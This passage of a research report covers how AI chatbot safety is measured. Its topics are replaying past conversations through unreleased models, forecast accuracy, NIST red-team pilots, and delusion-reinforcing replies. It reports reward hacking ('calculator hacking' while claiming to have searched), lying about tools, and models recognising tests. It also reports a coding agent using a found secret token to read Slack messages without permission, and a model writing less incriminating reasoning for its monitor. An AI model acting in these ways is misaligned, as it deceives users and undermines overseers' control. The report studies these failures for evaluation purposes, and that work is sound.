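People's accounts of harm can supply some of what the conversations leave out. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of harm, of which 102 described delusions. A relative can describe a lost job or a night in hospital that the user never mentioned to the chatbot. But the people who send such reports already believe a chatbot did harm, so the reports can't show how common the harm is. Relatives may also have seen little of the conversation they blame.

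Logs also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Some people have a manic episode in any given week whether or not they use ChatGPT, and they may write to a chatbot during it. OpenAI's 0.07% could therefore include people whom ChatGPT made worse, people it helped and people it didn't affect. Comparing the figure with the rate of psychosis in the general population wouldn't isolate ChatGPT's effect either, because its users may differ from other people and a sign in a conversation is not a diagnosis.

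Labels are more useful for finding causes when they come from an A/B test. If a classifier makes the same kinds of error on both versions, a large enough test can show that one version encourages more delusions, even if neither percentage is accurate. The errors can differ, however, if one version writes in a style that the classifier is more likely to flag.

It is also hard to learn from logs who gets hurt. Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT did not collect information such as users' gender or previous experience with AI. A company could have a classifier guess someone's age or illness from their messages, but some guesses would be wrong, and many users would object.

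### Who reads the conversations

Automatic labels protect privacy partly by limiting what researchers can check. In OpenAI's study, nobody read the main set of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels, so they couldn't check whether a surprising result came from the classifier misunderstanding a joke or a piece of fiction. Moore and colleagues could check this because participants had agreed to share their logs. The researchers had to revise their classifier many times to help it distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

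People do read ordinary users' conversations for other purposes. Cox (2026) reported in September in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Two weeks later, Cox (2026) reported in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* that contractors were reviewing prompts and images from users of Microsoft's Copilot.

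The main complaint is that users didn't knowingly agree to this. One person who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Two users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about how private their conversations are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

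Safety review has more serious consequences for the user. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes how automated systems and human reviewers identify and block harmful material. When the systems detect someone planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account, according to an August 2025 statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. The company can also refer serious threats to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* defends taking action against people who may be planning violence. Because many flags can be false, a human check before anyone calls the police also protects the user.

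Stored conversations can be used for purposes that people never expected. In its lawsuit with the New York Times, OpenAI objected to handing over users' chats. It said it was removing identifying details from the affected conversations and would push for the newspaper to see them only in a secure environment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous* reports that the researcher, Hitzig, warned that OpenAI could use what people had confided to target advertisements at them. Developers can also use old conversations to test new models.

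If people expect a stranger, an advertiser or the police to read their messages, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. Conversations about suicide could then become less common even if suicidal thoughts did not, and a company might mistake the change for an improvement. Asking permission would be more honest, but the users with the most to hide would probably be the least likely to agree.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers through secure repositories. This would let outsiders check a company's labels without anyone's conversations being made public. Removing names may not anonymise the records, though, because an acquaintance may easily recognise someone who has spent months telling a chatbot about their marriage, job and illness.

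## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

A search of chat records finds a failure only after people have run into it. The company with the health chatbot could use the same records before launch, by giving a new model the questions people asked the old one and checking its answers. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI does it and compares the forecasts with what happened after release.

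### The five steps

OpenAI first draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation only up to and including the sampled message. Suppose a man told the health chatbot about his heartburn, answered two questions and then mentioned that his left arm ached. If that last message were sampled, OpenAI would keep everything up to that point and delete the chatbot's reply about his arm, along with anything after it.

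The candidate model, the one awaiting release, then writes its own reply to the same message. Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. Fourth, the team settles on a grading prompt for each behaviour, measures how often the behaviour occurs and records that rate as its final forecast. If 12 in 100,000 replayed answers encourage self-harm, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. After the release, the team applies the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compares the rates with the forecasts.

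Users don't see the replayed answers, so a dangerous one hurts nobody, whereas in a staged release or an A/B test the company learns about a dangerous answer because somebody received it. Replay also saves staff from having to think up every situation in which a model might fail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of four GPT-5 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, encouraging emotional reliance and lying about the results of a search.

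The easiest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test for this, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and covers nine kinds of harmful content. Over three launches, there were 13 cases where the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues report that replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%).

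Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. There, it had found no bad replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change. That is a real weakness, but without those three cases, replay scores nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven out of ten. Across all 27 changes, large and small, replay predicted 20 correctly and Challenging Prompts 16.

Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the one model whose results the team had not seen when it made its final forecasts. The other nine came from earlier launches that the team analysed in retrospect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study alone.

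The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs, on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Making up facts, for example, was more than 50 times as common as giving unsafe help with self-harm in GPT-5.2 and more than 80 times as common in GPT-5.4, so almost any sensible forecast would rank them correctly. Using the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

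Before looking at the real GPT-5.4 results, the team had registered a test of whether replay would beat this assumption of no change. It scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count. If a forecast gives a rate of *p*, and *K* of *N* real replies show the behaviour, the penalty per reply is:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower penalty is better. Replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so it did not win the test (p = 0.66). Three behaviours largely decided the result, and the table shows them with two others, in cases per 100,000 replies:

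| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Replay's success with lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its failure with fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

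Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed more. It was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer deciding whether to launch doesn't know which rates will change, and knows only which forecasts differ from the current rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the actual rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), replay predicted a large drop, but the behaviour became more common.

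Comparing two replays is safer than comparing a replay with a real rate, because a fault in the replay software may affect both models in the same way. The team got its 92% by comparing two replays.

The history of the registered forecasts is also a reason for some caution. The team filed its first set on 6 March 2026, then improved its software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Afterwards it found a copying error that had favoured replay and another error that had weakened Challenging Prompts. With both corrected, replay still beat Challenging Prompts on rates (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this as confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the results. The March forecasts, the only ones filed before GPT-5.4's release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

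### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of misbehaviour to ChatGPT, sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers intended.

The team later replayed old conversations through GPT-5.1 and found that their automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before release. An advantage over searching existing records is that the old model's replies didn't need to contain any examples, because the new model produced them itself. But calculator hacking was fairly common for this kind of behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence of how well the audit can find new problems.

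The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The team had calculated in advance how common a new behaviour would have to be for the audit to catch it reliably. They assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. To be nearly certain of appearing that often, a behaviour would have to occur about 20 times on average, or roughly once in 35,000 conversations. The calculation therefore gives little assurance about rarer problems, and a single known success is not enough to establish that the audit would notice anything that appeared ten times.

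The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. OpenAI would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it more than tripled. Assuming no change would also have given a forecast that was too low, but only by a factor of about three.

To find the source of such errors, the team replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the questions were the same as in real use, so a large remaining difference pointed to the replay software or the tools available to the model. The team then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to see how much the change in questions mattered. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

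The researchers suspect the main cause was software that didn't generate replies the way ChatGPT's does, which they have since fixed. They also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. They had sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might work better.

OpenAI was already using replay to assess models before launch when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It published replay estimates with the release but warned that the method was "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased. It also suspected that the grader had flagged fabricated facts where there were none because personal details had been removed from the conversations, which would make the model look less honest than it was.

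### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some tests of model behaviour. A model might act well because it expects someone to grade it, then act worse with customers. It might also be careless because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Williams and colleagues give these results:

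| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested for good behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The traditional evaluations were easy to recognise, often because they contained exam-style questions or required a file called "solution.py". When the separate copy wrongly classified real conversations as tests, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

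Real and replayed conversations differ only in the last reply, so their close match is less surprising than it looks. The result mainly shows that people's ordinary requests don't look like tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that many of the company's existing tests also use real conversations and avoid the problem of looking like tests. The comparison therefore supports using real prompts in general, but doesn't show that replay hides a test better than Challenging Prompts would.

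The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* overstates the evidence by saying that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested". Two of the three measures can detect a suspicion only if the model writes it down. The third records what a separate copy of the model concludes when someone asks it directly.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it can also open files, run programs and send messages, and one task may involve hundreds of these actions. If OpenAI let an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems, the model could delete real data or leak secrets. But if the files and services are missing, the model will encounter errors that never occurred in the original task.

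Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate these systems. When the agent tried to read a file or contact a service, the second model made up a plausible response. It could consult the original agent's work, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past actions and their results, and read-only versions of some online services. If a command needed nothing outside the code, the second model could run it in the copy and return the real output.

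The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge, also a language model, the real and simulated versions of each task and asked it to pick the real one. The simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing.

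OpenAI used the method on Codex tasks before releasing GPT-5.5 and found the new model slightly worse behaved than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all the problems were minor. Staff grouped the flagged cases to see what had changed, which is more useful to a developer than a single score. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

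OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison in September, in which the company replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks through both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged tasks, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

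Despite the overall improvement, the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials such as passwords and keys.

Astra also seems to have suspected fairly often that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had produced. When OpenAI removed tasks in which either model showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This filtering answers part of the objection, but it misses cases where a model suspected a test and didn't say so in its reasoning.

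OpenAI gives more weight to its judge, which picked Astra's simulated work as the real version 42.6% of the time. But the judge saw two finished versions side by side, which differs from noticing something odd while working. A commenter on the paper's forum post says that tool errors and unexpectedly changed files can make models suspect a test, in both real and replayed work. An agent that checks more files or tries more commands than its predecessor may simply come across more oddities.

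Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could also come from Astra revealing less in its written reasoning. The monitor judged misbehaviour from that reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Astra also behaved better in other tests in the system card, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

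Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Users who agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models and compared the results with real ChatGPT rates.

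The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This accuracy might help an outside researcher decide what to investigate, but it is weak support for ranking two similar models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat could reveal a fault specific to one model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replayed chats at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the chats were more than a year older than the model. However, prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest. About two-thirds of the chats had only one or two user messages, and 3% were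 a single greeting, so they contain little of the long work that people now give to agents.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, by about threefold. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model expressed doubts in its reasoning.

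The public chats let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about high-risk behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't claim to know which explanation is right.

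They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. OpenAI's o3, used as a second judge, produced nearly the same ranking, but it might share the bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

OpenAI has asked other developers to test how well public chats predict the behaviour of their own models. None appears to have published such a test, or replay forecasts checked against real use. The evidence for the method therefore comes almost entirely from the company that developed it, and is based on data that others can't inspect.

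### What a replay leaves out

A replay regenerates only one reply, and the old model has already shaped the conversation. The man with heartburn may have mentioned his arm because the old health chatbot asked about other symptoms. If the new chatbot would have told him at the start that heartburn is nothing to worry about, he might never have mentioned it. In the replay, the new chatbot already knows about his arm, so it tells him to call an ambulance and passes a test it would have failed in real use.

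The researchers simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. They graded only the final reply, so the result doesn't show that longer conversations are safe. A longer replay would also need a simulated user to answer the new model, and simulated users tend to be more forthcoming than real ones.

A replay also can't show how a reply affects users, because no user reads it. A grader can label the reply as encouraging emotional reliance, but can't observe whether someone becomes attached to the chatbot or sees less of their friends. Even the forecast rate of such replies can be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast a slight fall, but the real rate rose about two and a half times.

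Replay could probably have caught the excessive flattery in HH, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but only if OpenAI had graded for it. The 20 behaviours in the study include reinforcing delusions and encouraging dependence, but not sycophancy.

The audit is supposed to catch problems that aren't on the list, but automated graders are better at finding problems that someone has described to them. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested this with its monitor for coding agents by removing the description of each known kind of misbehaviour in turn. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but gave fewer than half of them the rating that normally leads to human review.

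The people in the sample may also differ from the people most at risk. The ChatGPT study used conversations only from users who let the company train on their data, and it left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone who wants to discuss an affair or a suicide plan may well choose a temporary chat. Leaving out attachments also excludes questions about uploaded blood test results, which differ from questions about a cough described in text.

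Old conversations can't include uses that don't exist yet. If the health chatbot becomes able to order medicines, its old records won't include anyone who asked for a repeat prescription and received the wrong drug. A more capable model may also attract people with harder problems. OpenAI tested its forecasts on a series of fairly similar models, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts will hold after a large change in a model's abilities.

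Very rare failures are likely to be missing too. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, by the formula for staged releases. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. It could replay more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and correct for this when estimating rates, but that works only if the old records contain situations that would trigger the failure. OpenAI therefore still relies on red teaming for rare and severe harms.

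## Combining user evidence with red teaming

A red team can trigger a rare harmful failure without waiting for it to turn up in a sample of conversations. But a successful attack doesn't show how many customers will run into the failure or how it will affect them.

### From a possible failure to a rate

Suppose a red teamer tells the health chatbot about chest pain, insists that it is only anxiety, and gets the chatbot to agree. The company now knows that this can happen. To work out how often it happens to customers, it needs two more numbers:

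failure rate = share of conversations where the situation comes up × share of those where the chatbot fails

A conversation classifier can estimate how often the situation comes up, and staff can estimate how often the chatbot fails in it by reading a sample of the conversations the classifier finds. If the situation comes up in one conversation in 5,000 and the chatbot fails in 20% of those, it fails in one conversation in 25,000. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would give 40 false reassurances daily. Without the red team's lead, staff would have to read about 75,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

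Neither the red team's own success rate nor a score on a deliberately hard benchmark can supply the second number. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported that its updated model complied with its guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health. OpenAI had chosen those conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying 0.01% by the remaining 8% would give a nearly meaningless figure of one bad reply in 125,000 messages.

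Testers can also use user evidence to decide what to test. In 2020, OpenAI's language model powered the companion app Replika. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed that people trusted the technology at such times. She tested how it handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

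The forum posts showed who depended on the app, and Krueger's tests gave examples of what the underlying model might tell them. Neither the posts nor the tests showed how many people had received such guidance. OpenAI's staff argued over whether adults should be free to use companions like this, and the two companies eventually stopped working together.

### NIST's pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), the official report on NIST's ARIA pilot, covers seven applications that five organisations submitted for model testing, red teaming and field testing. Each application did one or more of three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals or planning travel.

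The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones, so volunteers could attack the applications safely. NIST used spoilers to represent private or dangerous information, dietary restrictions to represent the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and travel advice to represent confident falsehoods. But an application that gives away the end of a TV series would not necessarily give away someone's medical records, since developers usually work much harder to protect the records.

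NIST combined the results in an index on which a higher score means more risk. Red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires about their conversations, and trained annotators answered set questions about transcripts from all three kinds of test. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10. For red teaming and field testing, it summarised the annotators' and testers' answers separately, then averaged the two summaries to get a score. Model testing used scripted user messages, so its score came from the annotators' answers alone. An application's overall score was the highest of its three scores.

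NIST published these examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The travel planner is not necessarily safer than the meal planner. NIST warns that comparing the applications is not meaningful because each did a different task. The scores also have no error bars. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), written by NIST researchers who worked on the index, gives this as a reason not to use the index to rank models.

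### Why the three kinds of test disagreed

The meal planner did worst when the prompts came from an automated script instead of users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle automated single prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The script did include odd requests, such as one for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

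NIST's detailed scores help separate these explanations, because annotators answered five of the same questions about all three kinds of test. On those questions, the meal planner averaged 6.30 in model testing, 3.41 in red teaming and 2.84 in field testing. Annotators therefore saw fewer problems in the field testers' conversations too, so users missing problems can't be the main explanation. The other two remain plausible. So does chance, since Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples.

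The TV application had the opposite pattern, with field testing worst overall, but on the same five questions it did worst in red teaming, at 3.74, compared with 2.88 in field testing. The overall result was due to the testers' own opinions. They gave the application middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, although they generally said it hadn't revealed spoilers. It may have been too cautious and held back things they wanted to know. NIST counts withholding permitted information as a guardrail violation, just like revealing something forbidden, and annotators did find some violations in these conversations. Testers may also not have recognised spoilers for episodes they hadn't seen.

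The field-testing score also depends on whether the testers' scores are combined using the median or the mean. NIST took the median of the field testers' five questionnaire scores, but the mean of the red teamers' scores. For the TV application, the field testers' scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the field-testing score to 3.46, just below the red-teaming score.

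Annotators also had trouble deciding what counted as a violation, so the results depended partly on their judgement. Four of them made 964 judgements of risk. They found a guardrail violation in 185, found none in 445, and couldn't tell in 111. In the other 223, they had already answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question. NIST then gave its annotators feedback so that they would apply the rules consistently. The results after this calibration contain 49 violations and 218 conversations without one. Among the clear answers, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18%. The two sets of answers may not cover the same conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole drop.

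Some of the other questions barely distinguished the applications. In field testing, annotators' scores for irrelevant or superfluous information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, even though the three applications used different models for different tasks. Only two annotators worked on this category, and they made 65 judgements about content in the whole pilot. The nearly identical scores probably reflect the scale or the annotators more than the applications.

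The pilot was also too small to estimate prevalence. In 2024, the consultancy ML Strategies had described the planned field tests as large-scale, but Greenberg and colleagues report ratings from only 19 field testers, along with 51 red teamers. Even if all 19 had used the same application without trouble, NIST could only have ruled out that it fails for more than about 15% of users. The questionnaire also couldn't record what people did afterwards.

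NIST plans to fix several of these problems. In the pilot, it matched the questions to what the index was meant to measure only after testing had finished. In future it could match them while designing the evaluation, so that annotators and testers answer comparable questions. It also intends to calculate uncertainty and explore giving some answers more weight. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an evaluation in this style and shows how they form a holistic assessment.

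### From "I'll miss you" to a trial

The user research on ChatGPT's voice mode began with a remark by red teamers. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated on a livestream a voice that sighed, paused for breath and flirted so much that the company cut the sound. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside red teamers with early access thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

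A list of forbidden outputs would not have caught this, because the warning came from the behaviour of the red teamers, who had started to act like users. The chatbot may have broken no rule. The testers may have been joking, and people who test chatbots for a living aren't typical customers. But the remark gave OpenAI a reason to investigate whether a human-sounding voice made people attached to the chatbot.

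This led to OpenAI's classifier study of emotional use and to the 981-person trial with MIT. The trial tested whether voice was the cause, which the red teamers' remark could not establish, and found no clear effect.

OpenAI took a long time to add the findings to its routine tests. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. The emails weren't complaints, so a search for complaints would have missed them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that this "got it on our radar". OpenAI created its test sets for emotional reliance and mental health with an update that October, seven months after the emails and 17 months after the voice demonstration.

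### The same model through two interfaces

Researchers can design a test well and still run it on the wrong version of a product. They usually test a model through its API, which lets other programs send it messages, because this is cheap and easy to automate. But most people use a chat website or app, where the company may add its own instructions, safety filters and tools.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, compared ChatGPT's replies through the API and the chat website. The researchers chose 14 opening messages, mostly about conspiracies or signs of mania, and used each to start a conversation with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both interfaces. This made 56 conversations, each with 20 replies from ChatGPT. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was willing to be led into delusional thinking. Research assistants copied its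 messages into the website by hand.

Two assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for eight behaviours. Four were harmful, such as sycophancy and treating a delusion as true, and four were helpful, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. Each instance counted for one to three points, depending on its strength. The assistants' average scores per reply were:

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
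|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

An API test would have made ChatGPT-4o look much worse than the product people were using. The difference in harmful behaviour was about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. For ChatGPT-5, the API version looked slightly better than the website, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Since the gap between API and website may run in opposite directions for the two models, researchers can't correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

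Kirgis and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 on the website a sycophancy score of 0.78 per reply, counting a strong instance as three points. They conclude that it still showed nearly one instance per reply, which overstates the result. If every instance had been strong, there would have been only about one in every four replies. The study is also weak evidence of how common sycophancy is, because the researchers told the simulated user to follow the chatbot's lead.

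The 20-reply conversations revealed differences between the models that shorter tests would have missed. On the website, both models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth reply and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. They also reinforced delusions to a similar extent in the first few replies, but differed sharply in the second half. One assistant wrote that ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help early, but around the seventh turn "switched and started to escalate rapidly".

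Experts who tested GPT-5 in October 2025 agreed that it was safer but were less impressed by how it handled long conversations. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab compared it with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it gave specific, well-judged advice but couldn't detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. The Princeton scenarios were fairly blatant, and Vasan may have had subtler problems in mind.

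In one exchange, the simulated user told ChatGPT-5 that it had called a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance and finally that it had reached hospital, apparently chatting the whole time. ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout. Kirgis and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model isn't grounded in reality, but the exchange also shows that the simulated user wasn't behaving like a person in an emergency.

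The assistants often disagreed about individual replies. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 across all behaviours, ranging from 0.68 for suggesting help to 0.09 for harmful advice. GPT-5's scores correlated slightly better with each assistant's, at about 0.5. The main comparisons came out the same with every grader, so they are more reliable than the scores for harmful advice.

The team also compared its API results from early October 2025 with results for the same 14 openings from mid-August. According to the automatic grader, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but more helpful than harmful behaviour in October. The API name hadn't changed, but OpenAI states in its documentation that the name points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI updated that model on 3 October to handle sensitive conversations better, which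 may explain much of the change.

Repeating the safety test revealed that the product had changed, and the model seems to have improved. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the product can change completely the next day. Researchers should still report the date of each result as well as the model name, and test both interfaces on the same days so that they don't mistake an update for a difference between interfaces.

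### How old failures become new tests

OpenAI used several kinds of evidence to assess the October update. From live traffic, it estimated that replies in difficult mental health conversations broke its guidelines 65% less often after the update. Experts who reviewed 677 replies to challenging conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies than with GPT-4o. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for actual use and is relative to the model's previous version, while the expert review covered hard cases and used an older model as the baseline.

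Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that OpenAI defined the harms, measured them, checked its approach with experts, changed the model and product, and planned to continue repeating the process.

To evaluate future models, OpenAI built the new test sets around cases that its existing models had handled badly.

Testing a new model only on questions the old one got wrong can make the new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new health chatbot each give a bad answer to any question 10% of the time, at random. The company asks the old chatbot 1,000 questions and keeps the 100 or so that it got wrong. The old chatbot's recorded score on those questions is 0%, but the new one will get about 90% right. The old chatbot would also get about 90% right if it were asked again, so the company should retest it on the same questions before comparing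 the two.

A fresh run removes the effect of luck, but the test is still biased toward the old chatbot's weaknesses. If the old chatbot consistently misjudges chest pain and the new one consistently misjudges headaches, a test built from the old chatbot's mistakes will contain many cases of chest pain and may contain no headaches. Finding the new chatbot's weakness takes new red teaming or new conversations.

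Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI tested it on challenging requests from both real traffic and human red teaming. OpenAI reported that Astra answered these requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests. It also ran regression tests, which check whether an old fault has come back, using jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI says it then carried out new automated red teaming with its latest attack systems. Combining old and new tests makes sense because a model can pass every old test and still have a new weakness.

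For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic revised part of its test suite so that the longer conversations would reflect new kinds of adversarial behaviour. This makes the test more relevant, but its results are harder to compare with earlier ones unless Anthropic also runs the older models through the new version.

### When the results conflict

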